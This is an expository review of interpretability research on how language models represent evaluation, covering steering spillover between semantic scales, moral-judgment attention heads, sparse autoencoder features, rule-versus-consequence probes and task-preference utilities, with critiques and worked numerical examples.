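Intervening on the same direction also improved ratings of grammar and price. In the best layer, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed similar results. An effect counted as significant only if it was larger than the effect on ratings of animal size, so a general disturbance alone does not explain the improvement. An evaluative signal can therefore be largely independent of topic and still affect judgments about other kinds of value.

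Cho and colleagues describe this as repairing the entanglement by ablation, but double ablation reverses the moral component instead of removing it. Suppose a good deed adds two points to the price rating, all of it through the moral direction. Removing the component would then correct the rating, while reversing it would make the rating two points too low. If only one of the two points came through this direction, removal would leave the rating one point too high, and reversal would correct it. If double ablation succeeds where single ablation does less, that would therefore suggest that the reversed component is offsetting moral influence from elsewhere.

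The effect on moral ratings also suggests that the model uses more than this direction to judge morality. If the direction contained everything the model used, removing it would have brought the correlation with human ratings close to zero, and reversing it would have made the correlation strongly negative, but the correlation was still 0.68.

The price correlation also rose more, to 0.55, than removing an added moral influence would predict. By the same calculation as for grammar, a correlation of 0.20 would rise only to about 0.29. Choosing the best of the model's 28 layers could account for some of the difference. The model may also have been rating morality instead of price in some cases, then relied more on the object once the moral signal became unreliable.

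Reversing the grammar direction made grammar ratings less accurate, as expected, but in some layers it made moral ratings more accurate. Removing interference is a difficult way to explain this improvement, because grammatical errors had almost no influence on the moral ratings to begin with. Ratings can evidently improve after such an intervention for some other reason, which weakens the case that the grammar and price ratings improved because the values were disentangled.

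## Steering one quality of a word and changing others

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, a method for measuring people's associations with words. Participants rate each word on many scales between opposite adjectives, such as clean–dirty or fast–slow. Ratings on different scales are closely related. According to *Reward Is Assessed in Three Dimensions That Correspond to the Semantic Differential*, three factors capture about half of the variance in ratings: evaluation (good or bad), which is the most important, potency (strong or weak) and activity (calm or chaotic).

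The evaluation factor is less unified when people judge a narrow set of things. In *Two Types of Factors in the Analysis of Semantic Differential Attitude Data* (Mayerberg and Bean, 1978), 311 students rated six mathematical concepts, such as algebra and statistics, on 14 scales that all seemed to measure good and bad. The scales split into groups, with "simple" alongside "easy", "valuable" alongside "useful", and "good" in a group of its own. The relation between two scales can depend on what people are judging, which psychologists call concept–scale interaction. The choice of the three factors is also open to dispute, and *Ousiometrics* argues for power, danger and structure instead.

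### Directions for 32 scales

Kozlowski and Boutyline tested whether language models have a similar structure. They used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on 32 scales. They ran each word through two Llama models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the activations in one layer. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, such as good–bad and great–terrible, and averaged the differences in activations between the two words in each pair. Two Qwen models gave similar results.

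The words' positions along these directions correlated with the human ratings, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 for the weakest scale to above 0.8 for the strongest. When people's ratings on two scales were closely correlated, the directions for those scales also tended to have a high cosine similarity.

The first three principal components of the 32 directions accounted for over 45% of their variance in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one. If the directions were perpendicular, each component would account for 1/32 of the variance, and the first three together for 9.4%. The first component corresponded closely to good–bad. The three together spanned much the same space as the human factors, although the second and third did not match those factors one for one.

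These shares can arise even if no two scales are nearly identical. If every pair of directions had a cosine of 0.2, the first component alone would account for (1 + 31 × 0.2)/32 = 22.5% of the variance. The shares also depend on the choice of scales, since a survey with more synonyms for "good" would produce a larger first component.

### From beautiful to kind

To test whether the overlap affects what a model does, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the models which of two adjectives they associate more with a word, such as "soft" or "hard" for "piano". They then steered the models along a different scale, such as beautiful–ugly, and measured how much the probability of "soft" changed.

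They added the direction only at the word "piano", which appears twice in the prompt, so the steering can affect the answer only by changing the information that later tokens receive from "piano". Lu and colleagues, by contrast, steered at every token.

If **w** is the activation at the word and **f** is a direction of length 1, the steered activation is

**w**′ = **w** + 0.33‖**w**‖**f**.

Suppose that the beautiful–ugly and kind–cruel directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Pushing a word towards "beautiful" by 0.33 of its activation's length then also moves it towards "kind" by 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.165 of that length. With a cosine of 0.1, this unintended movement would be 0.033, and with a negative cosine the word would move towards "cruel".

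This geometric relationship would hold for any two vectors. The models' answers might not have reflected it, because later layers might not have used the kind–cruel direction. But the higher the cosine between two scales, the more steering along one changed the ratings on the other. This is good evidence that the models use these directions, or others close to them, when they rate words.

General goodness could explain much of the spillover. In the mixed arrangement from the example of cheese and war, suppose the first number stands for beauty, the second for kindness and the third for general goodness. The beautiful–ugly difference is then (2, 0, 2), the kind–cruel difference is (0, 2, 2), and their cosine is 0.5. They overlap only in the third number, so making a piano more beautiful makes it kinder only because it also makes it better. The cosines alone can't show that this happens in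 the models, since soft–hard and kind–cruel might overlap for a reason unrelated to goodness. Removing the first principal component from every direction and measuring the spillover again would help settle this.

Spillover was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but steering also had about a tenth of the effect on the scale it was aimed at. The weaker spillover therefore doesn't by itself show that larger models keep these qualities apart. If the intended effect falls from 30 percentage points to 3 and the spillover falls from 10 to 1, the two scales are as closely linked as before. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model mainly resists steering.

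Changes in probability can also understate an effect when the answer is already close to certain. Adding 1 to an answer's log-odds raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99% to only 99.6%. In the smallest Qwen model, many pairs of scales seemed to have almost no spillover because the model's answers were already close to 0% or 100%, but the spillover was visible in log-odds. The larger Llama model's first three components account for less of the variance (over 33%, compared with over 45%), which is better evidence of some extra separation, although noisier estimates of the directions would also lower that figure.

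The overlap is present even before a model's first layer. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) studied token embeddings, the fixed vectors a model looks up for each token before any processing. The study used 301 of the words and 28 scales in three Gemma models. Many pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Moving a word such as "winter" along one scale changed the models' ratings on other scales in proportion to the cosine. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, the average change was about 10 percentage points. Since embeddings are the same in every text, this part of the overlap can't come from the wording of the prompts.

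### Side effects on bias and politics

Steering has side effects beyond word ratings. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Durmus and colleagues steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, using only strengths that did little damage to the model's general knowledge. Each feature is a direction found by dictionary learning, which breaks activations down into many interpretable components.

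Raising a feature that was active in discussions of gender bias increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, but also increased its age bias score by 13%. Raising a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by about 50 percentage points, as intended. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9 points.

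The abortion feature did not seem to be active in texts about immigration, so no one could have predicted its side effect from the topics that activate it. One plausible explanation is that the feature partly represents conservative slant, which applies to both issues. Anthropic also warns that a feature's automated label describes the topics of the texts that activate it, but not necessarily the direction of its effect. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" might make answers more or less biased.

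These results come from multiple-choice questions with only ten sampled answers each, so small differences may be noise. In preliminary tests, prompt instructions had side effects comparable to those of steering, so some side effects may come from how the model connects the issues rather than from the steering method.

The side effects of steering also depend on how the direction is found. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared ways of finding a direction to reduce one kind of hallucination in a Llama model. A direction from principal component analysis also reduced a second kind of hallucination, while one from a difference in means increased it. The intended concept doesn't always change most, either. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered mathematical concepts in texts about narrower concepts that belong to them. Related concepts changed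 more than unrelated ones on average, but the steered concept's median rank by amount of change was 17th to 48th among the 136 concepts.

### Reading an attitude and changing it

A poor result from steering may also mean that the researchers chose a direction that is good for reading an attitude but bad for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses for truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They calculated a series of directions,

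**w**(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class (such as positive reviews), and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction gives little weight to dimensions that vary a lot within a class. As λ grows, it approaches the plain difference in means.

A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so Sadeghi and Becker set each direction's strength so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. The best probes had a small λ, close to the average variance per dimension, and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The best steering directions had a λ at least ten times that average variance, which made them closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering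 effect of the difference in means.

The example of beauty and kindness shows how this can happen. Suppose that general goodness, the third number, varies widely among beautiful things, because a lie or a weapon can be beautiful. Within each class, its variance is 100, and the first two numbers each have a variance of 1. The difference in means for beauty is (2, 0, 2). Dividing each entry by the corresponding variance gives the weights of the best probe, (2, 0, 0.02). The probe has an AUROC of 0.92, while the difference in means has an AUROC of 0.61. Now suppose that later layers compute beauty by adding the first and third numbers. A push along the probe then has only 71% of the effect of a push of the same length along the difference in means, because it leaves general goodness almost unchanged.

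In the same example, the probe for kindness is (0, 2, 0.02), which is almost exactly perpendicular to the probe for beauty. The differences in means for the two qualities still have a cosine of 0.5, so steering along one would also shift activations along the other. Perpendicular probes therefore don't guarantee that a researcher can change one attitude without changing another.

The distance between the best direction for probing and the best direction for steering depends on the texts used. When Sadeghi and Becker used different texts to probe and steer sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. When they used the same texts for both, that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, a direction close to the best probe steered 30% more strongly than the difference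 in means, even with matched texts. Still, in all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was.

This may help explain why steering with the truth directions that Ying and colleagues found with probes had such small effects. For some concepts, steering may not work at all. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports concepts that are present in the activations but do not respond to steering along a difference in means, because that direction is poorly aligned with the model's output.

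### What perpendicular directions leave out

One way to prevent spillover is to make the directions perpendicular. In the example, this means subtracting from the beauty direction its component along the kindness direction: (2, 0, 2) − ½(0, 2, 2) = (2, −1, 1). A push along the new direction no longer moves a word along kind–cruel, because the decrease in the number specific to kindness cancels the increase in general goodness. The push also adds only half as much general goodness as before.

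The loss grows with the number of scales. If all 32 scales had this structure, making the beauty direction perpendicular to the other 31 would leave only 1/32 of its general goodness.

Kozlowski and colleagues found signs of such a loss in token embeddings. They applied whitening, which removes the correlations between dimensions and gives them all the same variance. Whitening reduces spillover, but it also lowered the average correlation between the words' positions and human ratings by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap between directions is part of what the words mean. But whitening also magnifies dimensions that barely vary, so noise in those dimensions could explain some of the drop.

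Human ratings are also not always the right standard. Being kind is one way of being good, so removing all goodness from "kind" would change its meaning. Other overlaps between qualities are only associations or prejudices. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from word vectors, where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "nurse". Separating gender from profession corrects a mistake. So does separating moral goodness from grammar, which Cho and colleagues tried to do by reversing the moral direction.

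Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to separate warmth from sycophancy. Steering against sycophancy lowered its score from 85 to 46, but also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding a warmth vector raised warmth only to 30. With a method that gives each trait its own independent coordinate, warmth reached 42 or 43 at the same level of sycophancy (51.5), still well below its original level.

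Changing one coordinate still adds that trait's original vector to the activation, and the method does not make these vectors perpendicular, so some interference is expected. Much of the benefit seems to come from the method's second change, moving every activation to a chosen position along a direction instead of adding a fixed amount. For pairs of closely related traits, the unwanted influence of one trait on the other averaged 1.51 with ordinary steering and 0.83 with the full method. Setting positions without the independent coordinates gave 0.98 for the trait steered first and 0.36 for the one steered second, so the main effect of the coordinates was that the order no longer mattered.

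Ogasawara and colleagues also found that their data contained hardly any warm examples that weren't also sycophantic. A difference in means from such data will mix the two traits, just as it mixes topic and valence in ordinary text. *ConceptBasis* (2026) describes the same problem with images, where a direction for airplanes also picks up the sky, and corrects for it by estimating all the concepts in one regression. Researchers can also write examples in which the two qualities vary independently, as Du and colleagues did with tone and outcome.

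## Moral verdicts: the judgment and the standard it is made by

"Stealing medicine is wrong" and "Interrupting the speaker is rude" both condemn an action, but the first applies a moral standard and the second a standard of etiquette. A model might use one mechanism for both verdicts and represent the standard separately, or it might have a mechanism that makes only moral judgments. Psychologists disagree about the same question in people. Some treat moral judgment as a domain of its own, while others see it as one use of a general ability to evaluate conduct.

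In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini study moral judgment in 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They start with prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might continue with "justified" or "wrong". A component that affects this answer could depend on the moral content of the prompt, on the need to judge conduct by some norm, or just on the word "morally". Prompts of this kind alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

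The researchers therefore wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one phrase better than the other. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking the child. Other normative pairs involve a standard of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. The descriptive pairs involve no judgment of a person, such as a harvest after steady rain and one after severe drought.

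Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. The 227 pairs that met the agreement criteria comprised 80 moral, 107 other normative and 40 descriptive ones. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how far the difference was a moral matter, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the other normative pairs 0.2. Each phrase appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is" alone. The three explanations then predict different results:

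| What the component depends on | Moral compared with other normative pairs | Without the word "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Matters more for moral pairs | Still matters |
| Judgment by any norm | Matters equally for both | Still matters |
| The word "morally" | Matters equally for both | Stops mattering |

### Patching one head at a time

The components are attention heads. Liga and colleagues measured what a head contributes with activation patching. They ran a model on the worse version of a pair but replaced one head's output with its output for the better version. If the answer moves towards the one for the better version, that head carries some of the difference between the two. They scored the answer as the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "right", minus that of 14 negative ones.

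In each model, the researchers picked the ten heads whose effects on an earlier set of moral pairs most exceeded their effects on descriptive pairs. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs. These larger effects may not reflect specialization in morality, because the two sets of pairs also differed in their surrounding words and answer words. When the researchers compared the moral pairs with other normative pairs in the same "is morally" prompt, the average effect of a head was almost the same for both (a ratio of 1.03).

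To remove such overall differences, they divided each head's effect on a pair by the sum over all heads. If *e*(h) is the effect of head h, its share is

share(h) = |*e*(h)| / Σ |*e*(h′)|.

Suppose ten heads account for 20% of the total effect on moral pairs and 20% on etiquette pairs. The ratio of the two shares is then 1, even if every effect is twice as large on the moral pairs.

### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

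On the new pairs, the ratio of moral to other normative shares averaged 1.00 across the 14 models with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both ratios should have been clearly above 1 if the heads had specialized in moral content. The word "morally" does not explain the heads' role either, because their share without it was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

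The search might have missed heads specific to moral judgment, so Liga and colleagues also chose new heads using half of the new moral pairs. With the word "morally" in the prompt, these heads favoured the remaining moral pairs by a ratio of only 1.04. Heads chosen the same way on the other normative pairs favoured pairs of that kind by 1.01. Adding the word moved the point where the preference for the better version appeared from about half of the network's depth to two thirds, for both kinds of pair.

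Even "judgment by any norm" was too narrow a description of what the ten heads do. They accounted for about a fifth more of the total effect on normative pairs than on descriptive ones, but all the descriptive pairs were about things, so the researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share on these pairs was the same as on the normative pairs, although nobody's conduct was in question. The heads seem to belong to a general evaluation circuit, a group of components that helps the model judge good and bad of many kinds.

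Patching shows that a head can change the answer, but not how much the answer depends on that head. To test this, Liga and colleagues replaced the output of all ten heads with its average, which removes the information they contribute about the specific phrase. When the prompt did not include the word "morally", the models' preference for the better version fell by a median of 18% on moral pairs and 21% on other normative pairs. The effect was larger on 400 sentences from the ETHICS benchmark, half describing acceptable acts and half unacceptable ones. Averaging the ten heads' output reduced the difference in score between the two halves by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, while doing the same to ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

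One control suggests that the ten chosen heads do not matter more in general, which would have made random heads a weak comparison. When the model had to say which of two options contained a given word, removing the ten heads weakened its answer by 6% to 7%, and removing random heads weakened it by 5% to 6%.

In most of these experiments the model answers with a positive or negative word, so the heads might help it express a verdict rather than reach one, much like the Valence-Assent Axis. To test this, the researchers had the model choose between the two versions, labeled A and B. Removing the ten heads still weakened the preference by a median of 24% on moral pairs and 21% on other normative pairs. But the effect was larger than that of every random set in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs and 7 on other normative pairs. In the remaining models, it is unclear whether the circuit contributes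 much to the choice when no evaluative word is needed.

A single head could add one vector to the residual stream for cruelty and a perpendicular one for bad manners, so Liga and colleagues also compared directions. They computed each direction as the difference in means between better and worse versions, taken at the last token three quarters of the way through each model. The cosine between the direction from moral pairs and the direction from other normative pairs was between 0.72 and 0.94. Adding the direction from normative pairs also raised the scores of moral and descriptive phrases in all 14 models.

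These cosines compare averages over dozens of pairs, so they show that a shared component exists but not how much of the difference within a single pair it accounts for. The same limit applies to Du and colleagues' results on good and bad news. Steering along the shared direction raised the scores of both the better and the worse version of a pair, so the direction seems to represent a verdict that can apply to any phrase, or a tendency to say something positive.

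### What the models know about the standard

The models can tell the standards apart, even if the circuit treats them all alike. Liga and colleagues showed the models five examples and then asked them to complete sentences such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is a matter of". In 81% to 92% of cases, the models gave the word for the standard the annotators had chosen a higher probability than the words for the other four, where guessing would give 20%.

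Information about whether the standard is moral is present even when the model is not prompted for it. The researchers applied a Jacobian lens to the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. This method uses one layer's activations to estimate which words the model is likely to produce, treating the rest of the network as a fixed linear map. In the best layer, the estimated probability of words such as "morality" separated moral from other normative pairs with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, even though the prompt ended in just "is".

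Moral and prudential phrases usually differ in topic as well as standard, so the models might only be recognizing the topic. To test this, the researchers wrote 23 sets of "twins", such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. The first is a moral matter because it endangers someone else, and the second is a prudential one. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin in 90% of cases. It may have been detecting that another person was at risk, but the annotators' instructions defined a moral matter in much the same way.

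Knowledge of the standard has only a small effect on the verdict. The lens provides a direction for the moral words, and removing that direction weakened the verdicts on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of these eight models. The preference on other normative pairs fell by about half as much or not at all. Part of the effect may be on vocabulary rather than judgment, because the words that make up the score include "moral" and "immoral".

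The ten heads in the evaluation circuit shape the verdict and also carry information about the standard, but they account for about the same share of the effect whatever the standard is. A classifier could identify which of the five standards a pair involved 83% of the time from the output of these heads. It did equally well with the output of ten random heads, so information about the standard is available almost everywhere.

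Verdict and subject are thus largely separate in these models, with a weak link between them. The verdict still depends on the subject, since a model has to use what a phrase is about to decide whether it is good or bad. The twins show this dependence in the models' answers. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models distinguished the better version from the worse one more strongly when the harm would fall on someone else than when it would fall on the person acting, and no combination showed the opposite pattern.

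### Why "moral" features respond to the word "morally"

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. These learned vectors are called features, and a feature's weight is called its activation. Anthropic's steering experiments use dictionary learning, which is usually done with sparse autoencoders. Researchers often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so they may label a feature "moral" if it is active on moral prompts and inactive on neutral ones.

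Liga and colleagues examined 14 sparse autoencoders trained on seven of their models. Each had between 37 and 222 features that separated moral from neutral prompts. However, all the moral prompts ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral ones ended in "is typically". They swapped the endings and measured the average activation of the 91 apparently moral features in one autoencoder, trained on the smallest Llama model.

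| Content of the prompt | Ending | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Other normative | "morally" | 0.108 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | Original, mostly "typically" | 0.001 |

Moral content raises the activation of these features somewhat, but only if the prompt ends in "morally". Across all 14 autoencoders, descriptive phrases followed by "is morally" (such as one about a harvest after steady rain) activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases (such as one about comforting a child).

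The position of the word explains much of this. The researchers read the features at the last token, which was "morally", and a token's activation contains a lot of information about that token. When "Morally speaking" opened the sentence instead, the features were hardly more active than with no such word. With "ethically" at the end, they reached about four fifths of their usual level, and with "logically", about a third.

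The autoencoders also miss most of what distinguishes a good deed from a bad one. Let **d** be the difference between a model's activations for the two versions of a pair, and let **d̂** be the difference between the autoencoder's approximations of them. The proportion of the difference that the autoencoder captures is

R² = 1 − ‖**d** − **d̂**‖² / ‖**d**‖².

The median over the 14 autoencoders was 0.04 on the original pairs, and some values were negative, which is worse than assuming that the two versions have identical activations. In the autoencoders the researchers examined closely, the difference between the versions made up 4% to 11% of the activation's squared length, while the approximation error made up 16% to 29%. An autoencoder can therefore describe a prompt fairly well and still lose the verdict, so failing to find a feature for the verdict is weak evidence that the model has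 none.

Some features respond to moral content. Liga and colleagues used half of their data to select features that separated moral pairs from other normative pairs, then tested the effect of removing those features on the other half. When the prompt did not include the word "morally", removing them lowered the moral preference by 5% to 10% for 4 of 10 autoencoders and did not affect descriptive pairs.

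### Rules, consequences and a balanced design

People can judge the same act by a rule or by its consequences. Shi (2026, *Rule vs. Consequence*) tested whether three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters represent this difference in standard separately from the verdict. Some questions asked whether an action was acceptable given a social rule, and others asked whether it was acceptable "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". The training set had 180 questions for each combination of framing (rule or consequence) and correct answer (acceptable or unacceptable).

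Shi trained one probe for the framing and another for the answer. In the Qwen model, scores on the framing probe correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the correct answer. Scores on the answer probe correlated at 0.86 with the answer and 0.02 with the framing. In all three models, the correlation between the two probes' scores was below 0.04 in absolute value. Shi concludes that these models have separate directions for the style of moral reasoning and for the verdict.

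Balancing the four combinations is sensible because it prevents a probe from using the answer to predict the framing. But it also makes low correlations likely whatever the model represents. When two labels are uncorrelated, the squares of any score's correlations with them add up to at most 1. A score that correlates at 0.90 with the framing can therefore correlate at no more than √(1 − 0.90²) ≈ 0.44 with the answer.

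Training explains most of the remaining lack of correlation between the probes' scores. Shi measured the correlations on the 720 training questions, and each Qwen activation has 3,584 numbers. With more numbers than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on its training set, even random ones. Two probes that fit two balanced sets of labels well will have nearly uncorrelated scores.

A model that fused framing and verdict completely could also pass. Suppose it has an unrelated pattern for each of the four combinations:

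| Question | Activation | Score on framing probe (1, 1, −1, −1) | Score on answer probe (1, −1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, acceptable | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Rule, unacceptable | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| Consequence, acceptable | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| Consequence, unacceptable | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

Both probes are perfect and their scores have a correlation of exactly zero, yet "acceptable" under a rule has nothing in common with "acceptable" given the consequences. An answer probe trained only on the rule questions would be (1, −1, 0, 0), which scores both consequence questions 0. Training on one framing and testing on the other would therefore show whether the verdict is shared, but Shi reports no such test.

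Both probes were 100% accurate on 240 held-out questions from the same sources. That is suspiciously high for the answer probe, because the model's own answers were only 61% accurate. The model may fail to use what it represents, or the probe may rely on clues in how each source words its questions. Wording is clearly enough to identify the framing, since classifiers that used only words and word pairs, without any language model, were also 100% accurate. When Shi held out a source in which both framings begin in nearly the same way, the framing probe was 52% accurate.

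Shi also wrote 32 questions with new phrasing. The framing probe classified 19 of them correctly (59.4%), while guessing would get about 16 right. Guessing would do at least as well as 19 nearly one time in five. A detector that looked for hand-picked keywords got 24 right (75.0%), and the two word-based classifiers got 16 and 14. Shi acknowledges that the probe's advantage is modest and claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of the question, not that they have internalized different ways of moral reasoning.

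The steering results do not settle whether the framing direction is separate from the verdict. Shi reports that pushing activations along the framing direction at layer 10 of the Qwen model raised the log-odds of "acceptable" by 2.0 on rule questions whose correct answer was "acceptable". In a separate set of results for the same layer and stated strength, the log-odds on these questions fell by 1.1. Shi also says the push increased acceptance for all four combinations, which is hard to reconcile with a direction that does not affect the verdict. Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect, so the models' judgments do not depend on these particular directions.

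The most specific steering result comes from pairs of new questions in which the rule and the consequences call for opposite answers. Steering corrected 3 of 10 answers to the rule questions and changed none of the 10 answers to the consequence questions. But the log-odds also shifted considerably on the consequence questions, so those answers may have stayed the same only because the model gave them a higher probability to begin with, as Shi points out.

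### Detecting a moral subject

Many probes described as moral do not measure a verdict. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", with the first labelled moral and the second neutral. Early in the training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the probes' average accuracy across layers reached 96%, compared with 86% for a classifier that only counted words.

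These labels distinguish moral subjects from neutral ones, not good deeds from bad. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first higher for moral subjects and the second positive for good deeds and negative for bad ones. A rescue is then (3, 1), a betrayal is (3, −1), and a greeting is (0, 0). Subtracting the mean of the greetings from the mean of equal numbers of rescues and betrayals gives the direction (3, 0), whose dot product with either a rescue or a betrayal is 9. Even if all the moral examples were betrayals, the direction would be (3, −1), which scores a betrayal at 10, a rescue at 8 and a greeting at 0, so the rescue would still score much closer to the betrayal than to the greeting.

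The same pairs belong to six groups based on moral foundations theory, which divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each concern. All six probes were close to perfect, and the average cosine between their directions was 0.26. For six non-moral properties, including tense and grammaticality, the average was 0.013.

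The average cosine depends a great deal on the choice of neutral text. When Reblitz-Richardson compared all six non-moral properties with the same 40 neutral sentences, it rose to 0.53. Simple geometry gives a similar value. Suppose two concepts have average activations **a** and **b**, the neutral text has average activation **n**, and the three vectors are perpendicular with length 1. The cosine between **a** − **n** and **b** − **n** is then 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5, and the two directions overlap only because **n** is subtracted from both. The figure of 0.26 comes from neutral sentences matched to each moral sentence, which largely avoids this problem.

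The moral directions therefore share something, but it need not be approval or disapproval. Reblitz-Richardson calls detecting moral content "a low bar" and leaves open whether the shared part reflects morality or emotional charge in general. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes to separate moral dilemmas from neutral sentences, and found that each dilemma's direction overlapped about equally with the directions for the two concerns in conflict. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as the model representing the tension rather than a resolved judgment. But the labels did not include any judgment of the dilemmas, so nothing in the training would have led the probes to detect one.

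For each of five moral concerns, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes the average activation for scenarios about that concern and subtracts the average for scenarios about other concerns or about breaches of social convention. Moral scenarios and breaches of convention both involve violations, so subtracting one average from the other should largely cancel out disapproval and leave information about which concern is at stake.

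They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern. In the best layer of each of seven base models, the scores of posts about a concern and comparison posts differed by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is roughly 0.55 to 0.69, so the directions detect the concern in ordinary writing, but not reliably. Steering had more consistent effects. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, pushing along the direction raised the model's score for that concern on a questionnaire about moral values, and pushing the other way lowered it. A model can give more weight to loyalty in general without representing a verdict on any particular act, so this result does not show that a direction for a concern is also a direction for approval.

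Reblitz-Richardson also built 200 pairs that do differ in the verdict. Each pair keeps the verb fixed and changes the verdict with a milder word, as in lying to parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. The pairs came in four types, depending on whether the motive, the target, the consequence or a person's role changed. A probe trained on three types was 84.8% accurate on the fourth, averaged over the four choices of held-out type, compared with 59.8% for a word-counting classifier.

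Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model works out the moral value of an act from its context. The probe probably does capture something about the act as a whole, not just whether the changed word is positive or negative. "Humiliate" and "guilty" rarely occur in the same type of pair, so counting words would not work, but a probe could still rely on the model representing both words as bad. That would not work for every pair. Giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" stranger is better than giving it to a "wealthy" one, although hunger is the worse condition. Yet the probe's accuracy was at least 80% on each of the four types of pair, including the one with this example.

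## Preferences for tasks: a direction that follows the persona

Most of the experiments so far examined attitudes expressed in a text or in a verdict that the prompt asked for. Models also show preferences when they have to choose between tasks. For example, a chat model will usually choose to write a short story over a phishing email. To study how a model represents such preferences, researchers first have to measure them.

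### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" would not count as a preference. For each model, they then looked for a set of utilities, one number per outcome, that would account for all its choices.

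Models do not always give the same answer, so the method treats utility as a quantity that varies from one choice to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

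Suppose the square root is 1 for every pair, and a model picks a poem over an equation 84% of the time and the equation over a spreadsheet 84% of the time. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, each of these gaps in utility is 1. If the spreadsheet has a utility of 0, the equation has 1 and the poem has 2. The predicted probability of picking the poem over the spreadsheet is then Φ(2), or about 98%. If the model picked the poem only 60% of the time, no three utilities would fit all the choices. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every utility would leave the probabilities unchanged.

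Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of larger models fit a single scale of value better. But a good fit only shows that a model chooses as if it had such a scale. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, distinguishes scales that summarize choices from scales that produce them. To show that a model has the second kind, researchers have to find the scale inside the model and change it.

Gilg and colleagues tried to do this with choices between tasks instead of states of the world. Their 6,000 tasks came from five collections, including real questions to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. These tasks form almost 18 million pairs, but most are not worth testing, because the model's choice is predictable when the two tasks' utilities are far apart. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, about 15 comparisons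 per task were enough for repeated measurements to correlate at 0.94 with the original.

### Liking a task and recognizing its topic

Gilg and colleagues then trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, to predict the utility of a task. The probes read the activation at the end of a prompt that contained only that task, so the model was not comparing it with another. Gilg and colleagues call the learned direction the preference vector.

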